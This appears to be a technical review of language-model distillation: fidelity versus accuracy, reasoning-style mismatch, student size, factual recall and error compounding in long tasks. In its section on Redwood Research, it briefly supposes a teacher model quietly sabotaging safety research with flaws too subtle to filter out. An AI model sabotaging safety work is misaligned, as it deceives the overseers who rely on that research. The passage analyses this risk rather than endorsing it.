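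Training on traces does not remove the need for coverage, and may even increase it. *EKLAV* (2026) compared students that learned to rank tables by their relevance to a query. The student trained on full traces beat the one trained only on answers on every benchmark from the training domain, but the answer-only student won on three of the four benchmarks from other domains. Ranking tables is a narrow task, so this result does not establish a general rule, but a developer who chose a training method by its benchmark score and then used the model on something else could see the same reversal. The unfamiliar style of the traces may be part of the cause. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports that training on another model's responses can lower scores on unrelated tests until a little further training restores the student's own way of reasoning.

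### Right answers without the teacher's reasoning

A student can score as well as its teacher without behaving like it. Accuracy measures how often the student is right, and fidelity measures how closely its outputs agree with the teacher's, right or wrong. If both models solve 27 of 30 problems, they could fail the same three or have no failures in common.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) made the distinction prominent in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, a study of image classifiers. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, to train a student to copy a teacher with the same architecture. Even with the largest training set, the two chose the same category for less than 80% of new pictures. With little training data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which would be impossible if it copied the teacher perfectly.

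High agreement between a student and its teacher on an easy benchmark is, by itself, almost no evidence of what distillation did, because accurate models agree with each other anyway. Two models that each solve 27 of 30 problems must both be right on at least 24, so they agree on at least 80% even if neither has learned anything from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each student with one that had learned from a different, independent teacher. They found that a teacher's own student often agreed with it only slightly more than another teacher's student did.

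The main obstacle to high fidelity was optimisation, meaning that the training algorithm got stuck in a poor solution. The students often failed to match the teacher even on the training pictures, with agreement as low as 60% when those pictures were heavily distorted. When Stanton and colleagues started the student's parameters more than about a third of the way from random values to the teacher's, agreement rose to nearly 100%. The training pictures may also have been too limited to distinguish a student that matches the teacher everywhere from one that matches it only on those pictures, but adding more varied pictures raised agreement only slightly, to 86% at best in one set of experiments.

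A student can therefore differ from its teacher for reasons other than coverage. Still, most of the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so the experiments provide little evidence about kinds of input missing from training. The classifiers also started from random parameters, whereas a language-model student starts with much knowledge from pretraining.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) asked the same question about language models in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*. They tested students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six mathematics, eight common-sense and five instruction-following tasks. Distillation raised the smallest students' average reasoning scores by roughly 8 to 13%, but the 7B student's by 2% or less. In mathematics, students that agreed more often with the teacher's final answers did not score higher.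 The rank correlation between agreement and score was slightly negative on four of the six tasks and clearly negative on the other two, at −0.37 and −0.63. Students whose reasoning was worded more like the teacher's did not score higher either, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.01.

The negative correlations may not mean that copying the teacher was unhelpful. The tables label one variable as student performance, but the paper's discussion of similar tables treats it as the improvement from distillation. If it means improvement here too, a student that was already good had less room to improve and would often agree with the teacher because both were usually right, which would make the correlation negative. The teacher's signal did matter, since adding heavy noise to it cut one small student's mathematics score from 56% to 6%. The experiments also limited text to 256 tokens, far shorter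 than a modern reasoning trace. Still, they show that we can't infer from a good score that a student reasons like its teacher. A student that uses a different method may solve every benchmark problem but fail on realistic tasks where the teacher's method would have worked.

### Tracing sentences back to the teacher

Two recent papers look directly at what students learn from long traces and seem to reach opposite conclusions. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, asked whether a student still writes like its teacher on questions it has never seen, or goes back to its old habits. They let a distilled student answer new questions and split each answer into sentences. They then fed the same text to the teacher and to the original student, and computed how probable each model found every sentence. For a sentence of n tokens, the figure is

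p = exp[(1/n) Σ log pₖ],

the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which stops long sentences from looking improbable just because they are long.

Suppose the teacher assigns a sentence a probability of 0.6, the original student 0.2 and the distilled student 0.7. Liu and colleagues would count it as a teacher sentence, because the teacher assigns it a much higher probability than the original student did. If the teacher and the original student both assign it 0.3 and the distilled student assigns it 0.7, it is a boosted sentence, one that the student could already produce and that distillation made more likely.

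They examined three distilled models, including two from DeepSeek with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the model analyses the question and plans. In the two DeepSeek students, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers and boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones, so distillation had evidently strengthened some unhelpful habits.

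A correlation with correct answers doesn't show that the teacher sentences caused them. An easy problem might lead the student both to follow a standard plan and to get the answer right. Liu and colleagues have some better evidence from training new students. When a question had several teacher solutions, they used the one with the most teacher sentences, which raised average mathematics scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points over choosing a solution at random. But this method also favours longer solutions, so length could explain part of the gain. In a separate test, choosing science solutions this way improved scores in both science and mathematics.

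The method shows that students can apply a teacher's reasoning to new questions. But AIME and GPQA-Diamond questions are the kind of problem that people build reasoning datasets around. A new competition problem is still a familiar kind of task for the student, while the invoice week is an unfamiliar one.

### Does the student know when to think harder?

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* that distilled students copy the look of reasoning but not its function. They used problems for which psychologists had timed human participants, including arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday judgements about causes. If a model spends its effort as people do, it should write more on problems that take people longer. The correlation between the length of R1's reasoning and human response times was 0.64. It averaged 0.34 for six students that DeepSeek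 had trained on R1's outputs, and 0.53 for ordinary chat versions of the same six models. The students also resembled R1 slightly less than the chat versions did in which problems they reasoned about at greatest length, though that difference could be chance.

The correlation between answer length and human times drops from 0.53 to 0.34, so the student must have changed how it divides its effort between problems. Hu and colleagues instead conclude that the students lengthen their answers by a constant factor of about 2.44, whatever the difficulty. But if a student wrote 2.44 times as much as its chat version on every problem, the correlation would stay the same, because Hu and colleagues take logarithms of length, and multiplying every length by a constant adds the same amount to every logarithm. The factor of 2.44 also can't describe individual problems, because it compares average tokens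 divided by accuracy.

The 0.53 is also not a true "before" score, because the chat versions that Hu and colleagues deliberately used as baselines had their own instruction training. They are closer to parallel versions of the students than to their starting points. More importantly, human response time doesn't measure ability, since a problem that is slow for a person may be easy for a model. The students' pattern of effort was less human, but they averaged 90.0% accuracy across the tasks, compared with 85.7% for the chat versions.

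If we take the chat versions as the starting point, the students closed 78% of the accuracy gap with R1 on syllogisms and 55% on problems about relations such as "taller than". On everyday causal judgements they closed only about 10%, and three of the six students scored lower than their chat versions. Syllogisms follow formal rules, as mathematics does, while the causal judgements rely on common sense. We would expect this pattern from the coverage argument if R1's training traces contained more formal reasoning than common-sense reasoning. However, there were only 32 syllogisms, and the starting points are approximate.

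The two papers can both be right. One possible explanation, which neither paper tests, is that a student reproduces the teacher's ways of analysing a problem without learning how much work each problem needs. This would do little harm on a competition problem, where the student can write more than necessary and still succeed. It could do more harm in a week of office work, where someone has to decide that the discount policy needs checking and the supplier's address doesn't, and where small errors of judgement can build on each other.

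### Cheap distillation and work that nobody can check

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is much more optimistic about distillation than Gudibande and colleagues were. Its *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* argues that developers can already cheaply reproduce most or all of a strong model's performance by training a weaker one on its outputs. The main condition is that the examples demonstrate the abilities the developer wants, which may take a huge number of them.

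The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Redwood mainly considers a student about as large as its teacher, often the same pretrained model the teacher started from before reinforcement learning. The student then needs to learn only what reinforcement learning added, and Redwood thinks this takes far less computing power than the original reinforcement learning. It is less sure about pretraining. For example, it does not know whether distilling GPT-4.5 could produce an equally good base model with a fifth of the computing power. Gudibande and colleagues tried to make up a large difference in pretraining with a small amount of chat data, which is close to the worst case by Redwood's reasoning too.

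Redwood is interested in distillation partly as a way to copy a model's abilities without its dangerous tendencies, by choosing which examples the student sees. For the student to keep the teacher's ability to do AI safety research, the examples may have to include safety research. But if the teacher were quietly sabotaging that research, some of the flaws could be too subtle to filter out, and the student would be trained on them. Ordinary mistakes that nobody notices would get through in the same way.

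Safety research is an especially hard case. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes the work of making AI systems safe to rely on as open-ended and full of conceptual questions, and says people can't check its outputs effectively. This work is also very different from the tasks that developers can check for training and testing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for work that has no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is measuring whether an advanced AI would behave well when it could do serious harm. Researchers can't safely put it in that position, so they have to study something else, such as its honesty, and argue that this is a good enough guide to how it would behave.

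A student can imitate any text, so distillation doesn't strictly need a checker. But VibeThinker-3B's developers could discard a mathematics trace when its final answer was wrong, and *The Tasteful Agent* could score its student on unseen tasks because the questions had known answers. A developer could also collect a million pages of a teacher's safety research, but a flaw in a research plan might take years to show up. The developer would have no comparable way to tell which examples demonstrate the ability, or whether the student has learned it.

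## Reasoning the student copies but cannot use well

Fine-tuning a student on text that another model wrote can make it worse at tasks it could already do. In experiments from May 2026, researchers trained several open models on other models' replies to Alpaca, a set of ordinary chat requests. They then tested each student on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks: IFEval (following explicit instructions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), MATH-500, and a collection of Olympiad problems.

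The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and the Olympiad problems, though the loss varied a lot between student-teacher pairs. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder problems. An MMLU answer takes one token, while a hard mathematics problem takes a long chain of reasoning, so the damage seems to be to long reasoning. Alpaca contains a few simple mathematics problems, but removing them made no difference.

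### Why the scores fall

The researchers considered four explanations. The simplest, that the student imitates a teacher less capable than itself, accounts for at most part of the decline, because Qwen students also got worse after training on replies from the far stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Weaker teachers did tend to do more harm, mostly because of the Llama models, which are bad at mathematics. But a line fitted to all the student-teacher pairs still predicts a substantial loss when student and teacher are equally good.

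The damage from training on a text was only weakly related to how improbable the student found that text. Training on a teacher's lists of three-digit numbers did much less harm than training on its chat replies, although the student assigned the numbers lower probability. This counts against another explanation, that very improbable text harms the student by changing its parameters erratically.

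Fine-tuning might also act like random noise in the parameters, which should hurt the student everywhere. To test this, the researchers trained students on an equal mix of their own replies, marked "mode A" in the prompt, and the teacher's, marked "mode B". The students did badly in mode B but normally in mode A, which is hard to explain if noise had damaged their reasoning.

They favour the explanation that the student adopts the teacher's style of reasoning but reasons badly in it. Style here includes how a model breaks up a problem, which steps it checks and how it sets out its working. Qwen models, for example, write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, often even in chat. They stopped doing so after training on replies from Llama-8B. Reinforcement learning had trained them to reach correct answers in their own style, but not in Llama's.

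Several results are consistent with the student copying reasoning it cannot use well. When the researchers started a damaged Qwen student's answer with some text from the original Qwen, its score rose much faster than a Llama model's did with the same help. The comparison with Llama is informative because a good opening helps any model. Students that trained on replies without reasoning, and then reasoned at test time, also lost less performance. The researchers also put examples of the teacher's replies in the prompt during training and removed them for the test, so that the student would link the style to the prompt. This helped some students and did little for others.

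Tone alone does not seem to matter. The researchers had models answer in the voice of a pirate, then trained each one on its own replies. This lowered their scores only slightly, except on IFEval, which penalises some features of pirate talk. Presumably a model that talks like a pirate still follows its usual reasoning steps.

In a later experiment, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tested whether it matters which model rewrites the same training answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, then either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote them. The student kept more of its GPQA score when it trained on its own rewrites than on GPT-4.1's. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered the score, but those by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's family, lowered it about as little as the student's own. So a teacher's similarity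 to the student seems to matter more than its strength, at least on this one benchmark.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) similarly found that, in general, a model forgets more the further fine-tuning moves its outputs on the new task from what it would have written before. The number lists may be an exception, since they were improbable text but did little damage, though nobody measured how far they moved the students' outputs. Training settings also matter. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), changing the parameters less at each step substantially reduced the loss of general capabilities from fine-tuning on a specialised subject.

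### Whether the ability is still there

The best evidence for the style explanation is how easily the students recovered. The researchers trained each student on a small number of chat replies it had written before the off-model training, and its mathematics scores usually recovered quickly. A few replies to general chat requests could hardly have retaught Olympiad mathematics, so most of the ability must still have been in the parameters.

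The students did not always recover fully. In a version of the experiment that updated all the parameters instead of a small added set, Qwen recovered fully but Llama-70B did not. With up to 64 tries at each Olympiad problem, the gap between a damaged Qwen student and the original narrowed but did not close, and reinforcement learning on Olympiad problems helped inconsistently. All the students in the recovery test had learned from Llama-8B, so we know less about recovery after imitating a much stronger teacher.

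De la Fuente and Conmy found that Qwen3-32B lost part of its GPQA score after training on Claude Opus's reasoning and answers. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to general instructions from the start of training prevented most of the loss. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same instructions did not help, so the benefit came from Qwen's writing rather than the extra instructions.

These students got worse at mathematics, while the students this report is about do well at mathematics and badly elsewhere. The same mechanism could produce both results. A student trained on a huge number of mathematics traces gets plenty of practice using the teacher's style on mathematics. It might then use that style on supplier invoices, where it has had no practice.

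*Scale or Reason?* (2025), which compares students trained on reasoning traces with students trained on ordinary answers, offers some support for this. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter student scored 55.4 after training on reasoning traces about general subjects and 57.5 after training on mathematics traces. Both scores were higher than that of a 14-billion-parameter student trained on ordinary answers. But on general tasks, small students trained on mathematics traces did much worse than those trained on general traces, and the gap was smaller but still present at 14 billion parameters. Students trained on ordinary answers to the same mathematics problems did not fall behind in this way. Narrow coverage alone can't explain the difference, because both groups studied the same problems.

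### Long traces and small students

A student may also be too small to use what the teacher writes. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They compared training on solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, which writes long traces with backtracking and self-checking, with training on solutions from an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, which writes short ones. They also compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for some of the Qwen2.5 students.

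| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. The evidence that small students learn better from a small teacher is weaker. The small teacher's advantage over the 72B teacher was 3.5 points for the smallest student and less than a point for the next smallest, and the 3B student showed no advantage. The 7B and 32B students learned more from the 72B teacher, which is unsurprising because they were larger than the small teacher.

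Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the background knowledge to follow long traces, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics had a much smaller disadvantage with them. They also found that training most changed the probabilities of words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". "Wait" often introduces a check of earlier working, and a small student could easily learn to write the word without learning to find the mistake.

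These comparisons have a serious flaw because Li and colleagues compared students only after distillation. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated the experiments in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, added each student's score before distillation, and found that distillation had lowered the score in most cases. So the table mostly shows which traces lowered scores less. This closely resembles the off-model results, although Kajitsuka and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting in general and did not test reasoning style. Li and colleagues had also proposed mixing long and short traces as a remedy, but its apparent benefit came largely from different training settings, which updated the student's parameters fewer times.

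Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks where distillation would help. They chose 15 from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 points on average. They also included every problem each teacher had solved. The 2025 experiments had kept only the problems both teachers solved, which isolated the effect of the traces but removed one of the main advantages of a stronger teacher.

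Distillation now usually helped. In the comparison of teacher sizes, it helped consistently on 11 tasks, and eight of these still showed signs that the smallest students learned better from the weaker teacher. In the comparison of long and short traces, only two of ten tasks showed the corresponding pattern. One teacher was much more accurate than the other on two tasks, sorting words and closing brackets in the right order. On both, the stronger teacher's students did as well as or better than the weaker teacher's students at every size. The stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.9 times as many correct examples, which seems to explain most of its advantage.

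These results cover only two tasks, and each comes from a single training run and about 100 test questions. Still, a developer who has access to a much stronger teacher probably shouldn't reject it just because the student is small. The size mismatch between teacher and student matters more when two teachers are about equally good.

### Finishing the teacher's solution

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether a particular student can use a particular trace. The student sees the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and tries to finish it four times from each point. The solution's prefix recovery is the share of these 12 attempts that reach the right answer. If a student succeeds once from the 25% point, twice from 50% and all four times from 75%, prefix recovery is 7/12, or 58%.

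They applied this to 1,000 solutions and three Qwen3 students. Recovery averaged 71.0% for the student with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% for the one with 1.7 billion and 91.9% for the one with 4 billion. They had divided the solutions beforehand into 500 "robust" and 500 "fragile" ones, based on how likely the smallest student was to succeed. Recovery on the fragile solutions rose from 48.0% for the smallest student to 84.8% for the largest. On the robust ones, it was at least 94.0% for all three.

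For the smallest student, the difference between robust and fragile solutions fell from about 66 points when it was given a quarter of the solution to 23 points when it was given three quarters. The student could often complete the final steps of a fragile solution but not the earlier ones. A fully correct trace can therefore include a step that a small student can't produce from the preceding steps.

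The untrained student's chance of success and the length of the solution together explain about 60% of the variation in recovery, so some of that variation simply reflects the difficulty of the problem. Recovery is also relevant to the choice of training method. Training the student to match the teacher's full probabilities beat training it on the teacher's exact tokens by 15.8 points for fragile solutions and 8.8 points for robust ones. At a difficult step, the full probabilities include alternatives to the teacher's chosen token, and one of them may be easier for the student to continue from. Developers could use prefix recovery as a diagnostic before training.

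### Problems a student never solves

A student can do worse than its teacher on a problem because it never solves the problem, or because it solves it only sometimes. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) separated these two cases in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*. They improved an 8-billion-parameter teacher with reinforcement learning, then had the teacher and two untrained students each answer 7,496 MATH training problems eight times.

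| Result in eight tries | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Student never succeeds, teacher does | 23% | 7% |
| Student succeeds, but less often than teacher | 54% | 36% |
| Teacher has no lead | 23% | 56% |

Chen and colleagues call the first row a "knowledge gap", though it concerns finding solutions rather than recalling facts. For both students, unreliability was far more common than complete failure. Failing all eight tries is also fairly weak evidence that a student can't solve a problem. A student that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the first row must include some problems the student can occasionally solve.

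The distinction matters because the two kinds of problem respond to different training. There are two common ways to match a student's probabilities to its teacher's. Forward KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, averages the mismatch using the teacher's probabilities. Reverse KL, the version that produced the gains on fragile and robust solutions above, averages it using the student's. If p is the student's probability for a token, q is the teacher's and D is the total reverse KL at that position, the slope of each loss with respect to the token's score is

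forward: p − q

reverse: p(log(p/q) − D).

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The teacher gives each a probability of 0.5, and the student gives one of them 0.001. The slope of forward KL with respect to that token's score is −0.499, and the slope of reverse KL is about −0.007, so forward KL raises the score about 70 times as strongly. Reverse KL barely affects tokens with very low probability under the student, but it is good at suppressing tokens to which the student gives high probability and the teacher gives low probability.

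The experiments matched this prediction. With forward KL, the 0.6B student solved 46% of the test problems it had never solved before, compared with 40% for reverse KL. But it also got worse at 17% of the problems it had solved unreliably, compared with 13% for reverse KL. Some of the new solutions are luck, since the student got a second set of tries, but luck should help both methods about equally. Using each loss on the problems it suits worked better than using either alone.

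The students still lacked much of the teacher's ability. On 120 competition problems, the teacher scored about 41%. Standard on-policy distillation raised the 0.6B student from 1.0% to 8.9% and the 1.7B student from 6.1% to 19.6% (recovery ratios of 0.20 and 0.38). With the improved method, the 0.6B and 1.7B students got better on 50% and 62% of the test problems where reinforcement learning had improved the teacher, and a 4B student got better on 68%. Most of these results come from single training runs, and all are on mathematics.

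### Facts need room

Learning to reason like a teacher does not give a student the teacher's store of facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) argues that a small model's size limits the facts it can store much more than the reasoning methods it can learn. A model can store a method once, such as checking a result by substituting it back into the equation, and use it on any number of problems. But it has to store the year a particular museum was founded separately, because it can't work that out from anything else. If the year could be anything from 1500 to 2025, storing it takes about log₂ 525, or 9 bits. Earlier research suggests that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

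Li tested this by asking 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, about 1,300 questions on facts from well-known to obscure. Every tenfold increase in size raised recall by about 15.9 percentage points, and size explained 91% of the variation between models. Newer models were hardly better than older ones of the same size. The table shows how fast scores on several benchmarks rose after accounting for size.

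| Benchmark | Main demand | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science reasoning | 2.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.8 points |
| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 0.03 points |
| Li's questions | Factual recall | 0.1 points |

Although the GPQA-Diamond figure comes from 30 models and the SimpleQA figure from only 10, they suggest that better training has let small models catch up quickly in reasoning while their recall of facts has barely improved. Letting a model reason before it answers raised recall by an average of only 2.3 points in 30 comparisons, and it didn't help with the most obscure facts.

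Li's line implies that VibeThinker-3B would score about 37 points lower in factual recall than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2, which is 224 times larger, even though the two are about level on AIME. This is only an estimate, because Li did not test VibeThinker-3B and individual models can be well off the line. Declining to answer also scores the same as answering wrongly, so a cautious model can know more than its score suggests.

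Storage capacity is only part of the reason. At 2 bits per parameter, 3 billion parameters could in principle hold several hundred million founding years, far more than Li asked about. But the parameters also have to hold language and skills, and models tend to store the facts that appear most often in their training text. Larger models also store rarer facts. Distillation on mathematics traces helps little because the traces contain few of the missing facts.

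A developer can instead let the student look facts up. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025), a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that could retrieve relevant documents did about as well as a 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning training, especially at identifying health conditions. Reasoning training made a large difference, because the small model without it had trouble interpreting the documents it retrieved. Retrieval helps less when nobody has said what to look up. In the invoice week, a search could find the current discount policy, but only if the student treated the one it had as possibly out of date.

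## How small differences grow over long tasks

A student that has the right facts and reasons well may still make mistakes slightly more often than its teacher. Suppose the teacher gets each step of a task right 99.5% of the time and the student 99%. If mistakes are independent and a single one ruins the task, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes a task of T steps with probability p^T.

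| Steps | Teacher (99.5% per step) | Student (99% per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 90% |
| 50 | 78% | 61% |
| 200 | 37% | 13% |

On a benchmark of 30 ten-step problems, the expected gap is about one and a half problems, which noise could easily hide. At 200 steps, the teacher succeeds almost three times as often. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the longest task that a model with per-step accuracy p completes with probability s, which is ln s / ln p. For s = 0.5, that is 138 steps for the teacher and 69 for the student, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete.

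This example assumes the student's reliability stays constant. A student trained on teacher traces may do worse, because its reliability can fall as the task goes on.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

In the invoice week, the teacher checks the discount policy before using it, so every spreadsheet in its traces has the right discounts. The student learns how to continue from spreadsheets like these. When deployed, it skips the check and applies the old policy to the first invoice, which produces a wrong total unlike anything in its training data. When the supplier's payment doesn't match, the student has no example of tracing a mismatch to its own earlier mistake, so it asks the supplier for the difference and gets a puzzled reply that is even further from its training data.

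Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on how bad this can get. Let ε be the student's average chance of departing from the expert's choice in states the expert reaches, where a state is everything the student has to go on at that step. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps

student's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε.

In a task of T steps, the student has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε = 0.1%, mistakes spoil at most 0.1 steps on average in a 10-step task and 10 steps in a 100-step task. A task ten times as long can therefore have a hundred times as many spoiled steps.

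This is a worst case, but such cases exist. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output. The formula for the expected number of mistakes is what we would get if an error made every later output wrong until a second error cancelled it. For a model that errs 1% of the time on correct inputs, the formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

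If ε is instead the student's error rate in the states it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the new bound is no better than the old one. To lower the student's error rate in its own states, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which repeats a cycle in which the student attempts the task, the expert labels each state the student reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the student trains on these labels and all earlier ones.

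*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, for a given number of demonstrations, the performance gap between student and expert can grow in proportion to T rather than T², even if the student never trains on states it reaches itself. The result assumes that the expert always makes the same choice in the same state and that the student can represent the expert exactly, uses the same parameters at every step, and trains on the −log π loss. SFT satisfies the last two conditions. But a teacher model samples its tokens at random, and a small student may be unable to represent a large teacher. For experts that choose at random, Foster and colleagues prove that T² growth is unavoidable in the worst case, though they recover linear growth under a condition similar to a small u. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on whether mistakes can be corrected, which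 the theory can't determine.

### How real agents go wrong

Models must be able to recover from most wrong tokens. If every wrong token in a 5,000-token solution made the final answer wrong, a model that solves 90% of competition problems could make only about one error per 47,000 tokens. More likely, models often write something wrong and then correct it.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All the models except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, so two models can score the same on a one-step test but very differently on a long one.

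Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the conversation history, models made more new mistakes at turn 100, including very large models that were nearly perfect at that point with a correct history. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models tested date from 2025, and most current ones reason first, so this cause of compounding errors may now matter less, at least for simple sums.

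*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of increasing length and argues that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. With independent errors, it should have solved 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it solved only 22%. The average over all ten models, however, fell less than independent errors would predict. It was 76.3% on short tasks, which implies roughly 34% on the long ones, but the models averaged 50.5%. On the longest tasks, the average was slightly higher, at 52.1%. Assuming independent errors therefore seems to overestimate success on longer tasks for some models and underestimate it for others.

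*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used human labels for each step of about 2,400 agent runs in software engineering and computer use. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, these rates rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. Part of the increase must come from differences between runs, since a weak agent on a hard task makes many mistakes anyway. The rates imply that a streak of wrong steps lasts only about two steps on average. Agents soon return to sensible steps, but often without fixing the effects of their earlier mistakes. In 84% of failed runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

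Recovery depended heavily on the kind of task. Software agents still solved the task in 72% of the runs in which they made a mistake, compared with 19% for computer-use agents. Rahman and colleagues credit the environment, because software agents can detect a problem from a failing test or an error message. The agents' own reasoning overlooked the error 76% of the time, so a better ability to notice mistakes does not explain their higher recovery rate.

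We can add recovery to the opening example. Suppose each mistake is fatal only if the model fails to recover from it, and use the two measured rates as rough guides. (They apply to whole runs, not single mistakes.) Success over 200 steps is then:

| Chance of recovering from a mistake | Teacher (99.5% per step) | Student (99% per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 13% |
| 19% | 44% | 20% |
| 72% | 76% | 57% |

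A student that makes twice as many mistakes as its teacher still does better if it recovers from 72% of them and the teacher recovers from only 19% of its own. A student that learned the teacher's individual steps but not how to recover would fall much further behind than you would expect from its reliability on individual steps. Teacher traces with few mistakes also contain few examples of recovery.

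*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. In 95 other failed runs, by teams of agents, the original error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of these runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model labelled the runs. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes.

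*ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, found a similar pattern. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they forgot steps when no error message prompted them. Much office work gives no such prompt. For example, a spreadsheet usually shows no error when a discount is out of date.

Performance on long tasks doesn't always decline gradually. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline but not an established law. It cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models usually made a profit but every model had some runs that collapsed. The collapses were not clearly related to how full the model's context was. An average score can hide such collapses, and a student could match its teacher on most runs but collapse more often.

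### Grading the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The student writes an attempt y, one token at a time. The teacher then reads the attempt and computes the probability it would have given each token. The loss is

Σ [log π(yₜ | cₜ) − log q(yₜ | cₜ)],

where yₜ is the token at position t, cₜ is the question plus the text before it, π is the student's probability and q the teacher's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher 0.1, that term is log 8, or about 2.1, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 0.3 and the teacher 0.9, the term is −1.1 and training makes it more likely. Averaged over the student's attempts, the loss is the reverse KL divergence.

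Thinking Machines scores each token without considering its effect on later ones. Training can therefore use unfinished attempts, and the teacher only has to score the student's text, which takes much less compute than generating it. In one example, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher gives low scores to the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the final answer, because that answer is likely given the text before it.

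The developers of Qwen3 compared this method with reinforcement learning, starting from the same kind of distilled 8-billion-parameter student.

| Training | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on fixed text only | not reported | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4 | 63.3 |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6 | 61.3 |

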